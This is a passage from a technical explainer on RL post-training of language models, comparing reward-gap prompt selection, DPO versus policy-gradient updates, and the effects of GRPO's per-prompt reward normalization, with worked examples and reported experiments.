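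The gap was also a weak sign of a poor prompt. GPT-4 rated about 32% of the original prompts as low quality. Filtering by the gap reduced this only to 27%, while filtering by the rejected response's reward reduced it to 8%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that prompts with large gaps are not necessarily bad. Many that the filter removed were technical questions, such as requests for software help, where answers can easily be right or wrong.

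*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) came to the opposite conclusion with the same reward model. Its method, eva, prioritizes prompts with a large reward gap between the best and worst responses and has a language model write new variations of them. After a first round of DPO, Gemma-2-9B scored 51.6% on Arena-Hard. A further round with eva raised this to 60.1%, compared with 57.5% when eva chose prompts uniformly and 52.3% when it prioritized small gaps.

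However, choosing prompts by reward variance gave only 54.8%, even though variance, like the best-to-worst gap, measures how much rewards differ. On AlpacaEval 2, variance did slightly better than uniform choice, so some of these differences may be noise. Choosing prompts by the gap without rewriting them gave 55.3%, less than rewriting uniformly chosen prompts did, so rewriting seems to have mattered at least as much as selection.

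Differences between the prompts may explain part of the conflict. The WildChat prompts included fragments and nonsense, so a wide gap could easily come from confusion. Ye and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a more carefully assembled set, where a wide gap may more often mean that the task is hard but possible. *Less is More* (2025) also favours larger gaps, and gives low priority to response pairs that score nearly equally on any of its measures.

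Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that a reward gap leaves out what the policy has already learned. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy satisfies

$$\lambda\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

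The left side measures how far training has moved the policy towards the first response. Before training it is zero, so the whole reward gap remains to be learned. For example, with $\lambda=0.5$ and a gap of 1, the log-odds of the first response over the second should rise by 2. Once they have, the policy has nothing left to learn from the prompt, even though the reward gap is still 1. Huang and colleagues therefore ranked pairs by the size of the reward gap minus the size of the left side. Training on the top 40% by this measure worked better than training on pairs selected by either quantity alone.

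This supports the link between gaps and learning early in training, but only if the reward model is right. In one of their examples, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy's probabilities favoured the correct one by 5.5 on the same scale. The signed difference between these margins is 11.7, nearly seven times the average, so the pair would look extremely valuable for training. Their measure ignores the signs, so it gives 0.7, below the average.

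### From preference optimization to policy gradients

DPO uses the reward model only to decide which response is better. If $m$ stands for the left side of the formula above, with the chosen response first, the loss on a pair is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. At the first step $m$ is zero, and the pair pushes the parameters by

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big[\phi(y_{\text{chosen}})-\phi(y_{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the score function. RLOO, the policy-gradient method that Razin and colleagues used in 2025, gives a very similar update when it samples the same two responses:

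$$\frac{r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})}{2}\big[\phi(y_{\text{chosen}})-\phi(y_{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

The reward gap replaces the constant $\lambda$. In DPO, a prompt with a gap of 4 initially has the same weight as one with a gap of 0.1, but in RLOO it has 40 times the weight. The DPO results therefore show how useful prompts are when they start with equal weights. If prompts with large gaps are worse training material, unnormalized policy gradients would add to the problem by giving them the most weight.

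However, the two methods use responses differently. Suppose the policy garbles one joke in 64. At least one of 64 samples will be garbled about 63% of the time, and Yu and colleagues' method then uses a garbled joke as the rejected response. On this prompt, DPO would mostly train the policy to avoid a rare accident. A policy gradient would also include the differences between the other jokes, and garbled jokes would make up only 1/64 of the samples on average.

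Yu and colleagues also tried rejecting the response at the 25th percentile instead of the worst one. Without any filtering, this raised the Arena-Hard score from 37.9 to 40.7 and the WildBench score from 41.5 to 44.5, but made no difference on AlpacaEval 2. Part of the filter's benefit on the first two tests may therefore come from avoiding the worst responses, which matters less in a method that uses all the samples. They leave other kinds of reinforcement learning to future work.

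Ye and colleagues also ran eva with RLOO, preferring prompts with a large gap between the best response's score and the average. The Arena-Hard score rose from 52.6% with ordinary RLOO to 62.4% with eva. But they compared ways of choosing prompts only with DPO, so we can't tell how much of the RLOO gain came from favouring large gaps and how much came from training on newly written prompts.

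## What changes when each prompt's spread is divided out

With per-prompt normalization, a wider reward spread no longer gives a prompt a larger gradient. The reward model still determines which responses to that prompt become more likely.

The formatting and dosage questions have reward gaps of 2.94 and 0.41. When the policy gives each response half the time, their unnormalized gradients on the logit are 0.74 and 0.10. After the division both are 0.5, so the dosage question's share of the total gradient magnitude rises from 12% to 50%. The division equalizes the gradients regardless of how much each prompt matters. The increase seems appropriate for the dosage question, since the right dose matters more than a clean table, but a request for a birthday poem with the same gap of 0.41 between its two responses would also get 50%.

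### What normalized pass-or-fail rewards maximize

When a verifier, a program that checks answers, gives 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one, a prompt with success rate $p$ has a spread of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The normalized gradient is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

Standard GRPO therefore raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average of $p$. This result holds for large groups, and Bay and Yearick credit it to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Statisticians have long applied the same function to proportions because it makes the sampling error nearly the same at every value of $p$.

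The function is steepest near 0 and 1. Raising a success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, adds 0.083 to the function, but raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020. All three changes add the same amount to the average success rate. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, call this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. It is a bias if the developer wants the highest average success rate, but a developer who cares more about the hardest problems might choose some of this extra weight.

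The extra weight does not make extreme prompts dominate. For the two-response case, the gradients on the logit are:

| Success rate | Multiplier (1 / spread) | Unnormalized gradient | Normalized gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 10.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

A prompt with a success rate of 0.5 still has the largest gradient, but it is now 5 times as large as the gradient at 0.01, down from 25 times. Learning on hard prompts speeds up as a result. With a separate logit for each prompt, raising $p$ from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 20 units of time instead of 108, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 takes 5.3 instead of 13.3.

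The effect is weaker in small groups. At a success rate of 5%, all eight responses in a group fail about 66% of the time, and the group then contributes nothing with or without normalization. Bay and Yearick calculate that the average normalized gradient for groups of eight is 54% of its large-group value at a success rate of 5%, compared with 93% at 50%. Without normalization, the gradient at a success rate of 50% is 5.3 times the gradient at 5%. Normalization lowers that ratio to 2.3 in very large groups but only to about 4.0 in groups of eight. Bringing the average normalized gradient within 5% of its large-group value requires 11 responses per group at a success rate of 50% and 69 at 5%.

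Bay and Yearick also estimated that normalization raises the share of gradient weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7% across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates. In a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each controlled by its own logit, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled.

The arcsine formula depends on a prompt's success rate determining its spread. Under a learned reward model, two policies can have the same mean reward on a prompt but different spreads, so normalized training generally does not maximize any fixed function of the policy. A small step along one prompt's normalized gradient still raises the expected reward on that prompt, but the weight each prompt gets relative to the others depends on how their spreads change during training.

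### Near-ties under a learned reward model

With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of eight that contains both passes and failures has a spread of at least 0.33. Learned scores have no such minimum, so the divisor can be tiny:

| | Clear differences | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 2.00, 1.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.010, 1.005, 0.995, 0.990 |
| Range | 2 | 0.02 |
| Reward spread | 0.79 | 0.0079 |
| Unnormalized advantage | 1.00, 0.50, −0.50, −1.00 | 0.010, 0.005, −0.005, −0.010 |
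| Normalized advantage | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 | 1.26, 0.63, −0.63, −1.26 |

The normalized advantages match exactly, as they did for prompts A and B. Even if the groups' rewards had different patterns, the squares of each group's four normalized advantages would still add up to 4, so in that sense the groups would have the same total weight.

Suppose the reward model also makes errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 on both prompts, unrelated to the real differences. On the first prompt, the spread stays at 0.79 and error accounts for less than 1% of the reward variance. On the second, the near-tie, the spread rises from 0.0079 to 0.051 and error accounts for 98% of the variance. Without normalization, the errors affect the policy equally on both prompts. Dividing by the spread makes their effect about 16 times as large on the near-tie as on the first prompt, and nearly everything the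 policy learns from the near-tie is error.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, make the same argument, concluding that dividing by the spread helps when rewards are reliable but hurts when they are noisy and close together. They treat the error as random noise, but a reward model with fixed parameters repeats its errors at every step, so the problem may be worse than they suggest.

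However, dividing by the spread also limits the effect of large errors. If the reward model overrates one response by 10 points, that prompt's unnormalized gradient can outweigh those of many other prompts. After normalization, the gradient still points in the same wrong direction, but the group's squared advantages add up to no more than any other group's. Normalization therefore magnifies errors on near-ties and shrinks errors that produce very wide spreads. Which effect matters more depends on how many training prompts are near-ties and how often the reward model makes extreme mistakes.

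A verifier that makes mistakes can produce something like a near-tie. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study pass-or-fail rewards that flip at random. If a wrong answer passes with probability $\rho^+$ and a right one fails with probability $\rho^-$, the observed success rate is

$$F=\rho^++(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,p$$

and normalization multiplies the gradient of the real success rate by

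$$\frac{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}{\sqrt{F(1-F)}}$$

instead of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The numerator weakens the signal, but the flips also keep the divisor away from zero. If both error rates are 10%, the multiplier is 2.6 at $p=0.01$ and 1.6 at $p=0.5$, compared with 10.1 and 2.0 without flips. So the flips remove most of the extra weight on hard prompts. They also create groups with nothing to teach. When all eight answers are wrong, at least one passes by mistake 57% of the time, and normalization then gives the group as much weight as a group with real successes. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, under a penalty for drifting from the starting model, GRPO with such flips settles at a lower success rate than GRPO with a perfect verifier.

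### Removing the division with a learned reward model

Li and colleagues tested their argument by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with eight responses per prompt. The reward model, Athene-RM-8B, gives each response a graded score.

The experiment compared GRPO with and without the division for three rewards. The first was the reward model's score alone. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group. One measure counted four-word sequences that no other response contained, and the other used a trained classifier to judge whether two responses meant the same thing. The last column of the table shows how many meaningfully different answers the trained policy gave to the same prompt in NoveltyBench, a test of variety.

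| Reward | Divided by spread? | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality alone | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality alone | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × new word sequences | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
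| Quality × new meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved eight of the nine results, and the ninth declined by an amount well within the margin of error. This is the most direct evidence here on learned rewards, and it supports leaving the prompts' spreads unequal.

This comparison does not establish why the unnormalized version did better. Li and colleagues did not measure whether prompts with nearly tied rewards made the normalized version worse, so prompts with widely spread rewards might have been more useful for some other reason. Removing the division also changes the overall size of the advantages. Adam cancels most of that change, but not its effect on the balance between the rewards and the small penalty for drifting from the starting model. Comparing per-prompt normalization with batch normalization would have come closer to isolating the effect of the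 prompts' relative weights. The benchmark scores are averages, so they do not show whether the policy improved on prompts with higher stakes.

When the same researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with a verifier, the division made almost no difference. The average success rate on four sets of competition problems was 23.4% with it and 23.5% without, and the chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts was 53.4% in both cases. The researchers attribute this to the lack of noise in the rewards. The divisor's limited range may also be a reason, since with eight pass-or-fail responses it can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.5.

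### Mathematics problems and the curvature explanation

Ge and colleagues found a clearer benefit from normalization, also with a verifier. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 500 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which they split into easy and hard problems. They also used level 2 of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The table shows the final accuracy, averaged over three runs:

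| Advantage | GSM8K, easy | GSM8K, hard | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt normalization | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch normalization | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| Unnormalized | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The comparison with batch normalization better isolates the effect of the balance between prompts. Per-prompt normalization scored 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points higher than batch normalization, which scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than no normalization. Batch normalization and no normalization give the prompts in a batch the same relative weights, so part of the larger gap between per-prompt normalization and no normalization probably comes from something other than the balance between prompts, such as changes in the common divisor from batch to batch.

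All three methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, per-prompt normalization led the unnormalized version by about 7 points on hard GSM8K problems, but the gap shrank to about 3 by the end. Ge and colleagues suggest that the prompts with nonzero gradients had similar success rates at first, so their divisors were similar, and that the division had more effect once the success rates diverged.

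They explain the benefit with the earlier curvature argument, that a prompt with a small spread can safely take a longer step. To check this, they compared each prompt's reward variance with its Fisher information, which is easier to estimate than curvature. The correlation was 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training and about zero when they measured them at different points. The positive correlation fits the explanation, but the test is only indirect because Fisher information measures how sensitive the response probabilities are to the parameters.

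The proof for per-prompt normalization also requires the prompts' gradients to be perpendicular, so that a longer step on one prompt does not disturb another. Ge and colleagues measured the cosine between the gradients of 4,950 pairs of prompts, which is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular and 1 or −1 when they point in the same or opposite directions. The cosines were close to zero at the start but spread out during training, reaching a standard deviation of about 0.13. Normalization's lead stopped growing around the same time. A simpler explanation for this on easy problems is that accuracy was already close to 100%.

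With the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the results depended on the training problems. After 400 steps on the harder levels of MATH, per-prompt normalization scored about 2 points higher than batch normalization and about 6 points higher than no normalization on AMC, a separate set of competition problems, though with only one run per method. Ge and colleagues then trained the model on problems from all levels, 68% of which it could already solve. Averaged over three runs and the last three evaluations, its accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% with per-prompt normalization, 85.4% with batch normalization and 86.1% with no normalization. These differences are no larger than the typical variation between runs. The division changed little because few problems still produced a gradient, and those that did had similar success rates.

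The curvature argument applies only partly to learned rewards, because it is about step length and assumes the reward is correct. If the reward differences between nearly tied responses are mostly error, normalization lets the policy move quickly and stably towards the wrong responses.

### Control tasks with very unequal spreads

Graded rewards can cause problems even when they contain no error. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pole (Pendulum) and making a two-legged figure run (HalfCheetah). Episodes lasted 5, 25 or 200 actions, and the simulator calculated the rewards exactly. Each group consisted of 16 episodes from the same starting position, so each starting position corresponded to a prompt. Every update had the same length, so multiplying all the advantages by a common number would not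 have changed the update. Comparing GRPO with and without the division therefore isolates the effect of the groups' relative weights.

To measure how unequal the groups were, Wei and colleagues divided the 95th percentile of their reward spreads by the 5th.

| Task | Ratio of large to small spreads | Effect of dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, all lengths | Up to about 3 | Almost none |
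| Pendulum, 200 actions | Up to about 3 | Almost none |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | 22, rising to 657 | Lower scores |
| Pendulum, 5 actions | Up to 300,000 | Almost none |

In every task but one, the mean scores with and without the division differed by at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was Pendulum with 25 actions, where the division lowered the score. Some starting positions in that task led to nearly the same reward whatever the policy did. The division gave these positions as much weight as those where the policy could gain the most. Following their gradients raised the reward very little but added as much sampling noise to the update as following any others.

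The ratio alone does not predict the damage. It was far higher with 5 actions, but that task was so easy that with four episodes per update the policy scored within 0.001 of what it scored with 4,096. When so few episodes are enough, giving much of the batch to uninformative groups does little harm. Training a language model on difficult and varied prompts is probably more like the 25-action case, although how unequal the spreads are will depend on the reward model and the prompts.

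### Forecasts that become too confident

In forecasting, the policy needs the information in the size of a reward difference. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search news articles and give a probability for each possible outcome of an event. The rewards came from what actually happened rather than from a learned reward model or a pass-or-fail verifier.

The main reward was the negative of the Brier score. A forecast that an event has probability $f$ gets a Brier score of $2(1-f)^2$ if the event happens and $2f^2$ if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability.

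Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and all the forecasts in a group are close to 70%. If the event happens, a small increase in a forecast $f$ improves its score at a rate of $4(1-f)=1.2$. If it doesn't, the same increase worsens the score at a rate of $4f=2.8$. The average effect is $0.7\times1.2-0.3\times2.8=0$, so unnormalized training leaves the forecast at 70%.

Every response in a group shares the same outcome, so the spread of the group's scores is also proportional to 1.2 or 2.8. Dividing by the spread makes the two pushes equal in size, and the average becomes $0.7-0.3=0.4$ in favour of a higher forecast. More generally, Ye and colleagues show that normalization in large groups replaces the true probability $q_k$ of outcome $k$ with a target proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the group's scores if that outcome occurs (ignoring the tiny constant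 in the divisor). In the example, the target is about 84%. As the forecasts rise towards the target, it rises too, so they keep moving towards certainty. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes.

The two outcomes act like two conflicting prompts that share a parameter. The unnormalized rewards weighted them correctly relative to each other because the scores were on a common scale, and the division removed that information.

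Ye and colleagues tested this with two reward functions, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. The untrained model had an average Brier score of 0.731. After 39 training steps, the results were:

| Reward used in training | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Invalid forecasts with division | Invalid forecasts without division |
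|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 of 3,188 | 3 of 3,188 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 of 3,188 | 13 of 3,188 |

With the division, training made the forecasts worse than before. Invalid forecasts received the worst possible score, which accounts for about half of the difference in the first row but cannot explain the second. The difference also remained when Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both versions. The division did not significantly change how often a forecast's most likely outcome occurred. The forecasts got worse mainly because their probabilities were overconfident, as in the example.

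### Between full division and none

A developer can also remove part of the differences in spread. Many such rules multiply each unnormalized advantage by a number that depends only on its prompt. The table shows the standard deviation of a prompt's advantages after several of these rules, for reward spreads from 0.01 to 10:

| Rule | Spread 0.01 | Spread 0.1 | Spread 1 | Spread 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
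| No division | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Full division | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Divisor never below 0.1 (floor) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 added to the divisor | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Divisor never above 1 (cap) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| Division by the square root of the spread | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 3.16 |

A floor on the divisor limits the magnification of near-ties. It is justified only if differences below the floor are mostly error and the size of that error is about the same on every prompt. One way to choose the floor is to score several paraphrases of the same response, which should get equal rewards, and measure how much their rewards vary. The floor must also change with the overall scale of the reward model. Implementations already add a constant to the divisor, but it is far too small to help. Ye and colleagues used one millionth, which would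 barely affect a spread of 0.01.

A floor has a drawback because some small differences are real. A high floor could keep the gradient small on the dosage question, for example, where the right and wrong answers may differ by a single digit.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose spread is exactly zero. When a verifier assigns the rewards, this removes groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails. Learned scores are almost never equal, so the same filter would keep almost all groups with nearly tied scores unless the developer raised its threshold.

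Unlike a floor, a cap on the divisor still magnifies near-ties but lets prompts with very wide spreads keep their extra weight. This makes sense only if the widest spreads reflect high stakes and small differences are reliable. The joke request with one garbled answer had a spread of 3.46, so under a cap of 1 it would have over three times the weight of a prompt with a spread of 1.

Partial powers, such as the square root in the table, shrink the differences between prompts without removing them. They assume that the spread says something about a prompt's importance but exaggerates it. This could be true if judges choose more consistently when the stakes are higher. In the earlier example where noise fell with the square root of the stakes, 100 times the stakes produced 1,000 times the reward gap. Dividing by the cube root of the spread would bring that ratio back to 100. If noise instead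 rises with the square root of the stakes, the reward gap is only 10 times as large, and the developer would have to multiply the advantages by the spread to recover a ratio of 100. Dividing would then be a step in the wrong direction. (Both corrections assume that the policy's response probabilities are the same on the two prompts.)

For pass-or-fail rewards, dividing by the spread to the power 0, 1 or 2 makes training raise the average of $p$, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ or $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, respectively, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate. When a prompt has two possible responses, dividing by the square of the spread makes the gradient on the logit the same at every success rate. If a learned reward separates the two responses by a gap $D$, that gradient is $1/D$, so the prompts with the narrowest gaps would have the largest gradients.

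Explicit prompt weights replace the spread with a judgement about importance. The developer normalizes the advantages and then multiplies them by a chosen number, for example 10 for medical questions and 1 for poems. This assumes that someone can rate the prompts sensibly. Also, to follow the gradient of real value, the weight should equal the standard deviation of value over the policy's current responses, which changes during training. When all the answers to a medical question are good, this standard deviation is close to zero, but the fixed weight is still 10. Normalization then magnifies the trivial differences between those answers, and the weight makes them count ten times as much. A floor on the divisor would reduce this problem.

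Finally, a developer can restore the original balance through sampling. Ge and colleagues propose this in IS-GRPO, short for importance-sampling GRPO. The method draws each prompt with a probability proportional to its spread and then applies the usual normalization. If prompt $i$ has spread $s_i$ and gradient $g_i$, the expected update is

$$\sum_i\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}\cdot\frac{g_i}{s_i}=\frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

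which points in the same direction as the sum of the unnormalized gradients. In the original example, prompt A's spread was 7.5 times prompt B's. IS-GRPO would draw A 7.5 times as often, but the two would push equally hard each time. So A keeps its larger influence without ever dominating a single update. Ge and colleagues also prove a convergence guarantee for IS-GRPO that does not require perpendicular gradients.

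The exact spreads are unknown, so the program keeps a running estimate for each prompt and updates it whenever it draws that prompt. In the experiment where the 7-billion-parameter model could already solve most of the problems, IS-GRPO reached 87.1% accuracy, compared with 86.1% for unnormalized training and 85.9% for standard GRPO. At step 50 it led unnormalized training by 3.5 points. Runs varied enough that this early lead could be partly chance. Since IS-GRPO and unnormalized training have the same expected direction, any real gain probably came from spending fewer samples on problems the model had already solved.

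These experiments used a verifier. With a learned reward model, the same procedure would draw prompts with wide spreads more often, even when the reward model's errors caused the wide spread. It would rarely draw near-ties, which would offset the magnification of their errors, but it would also draw the dosage question less often than the formatting question.
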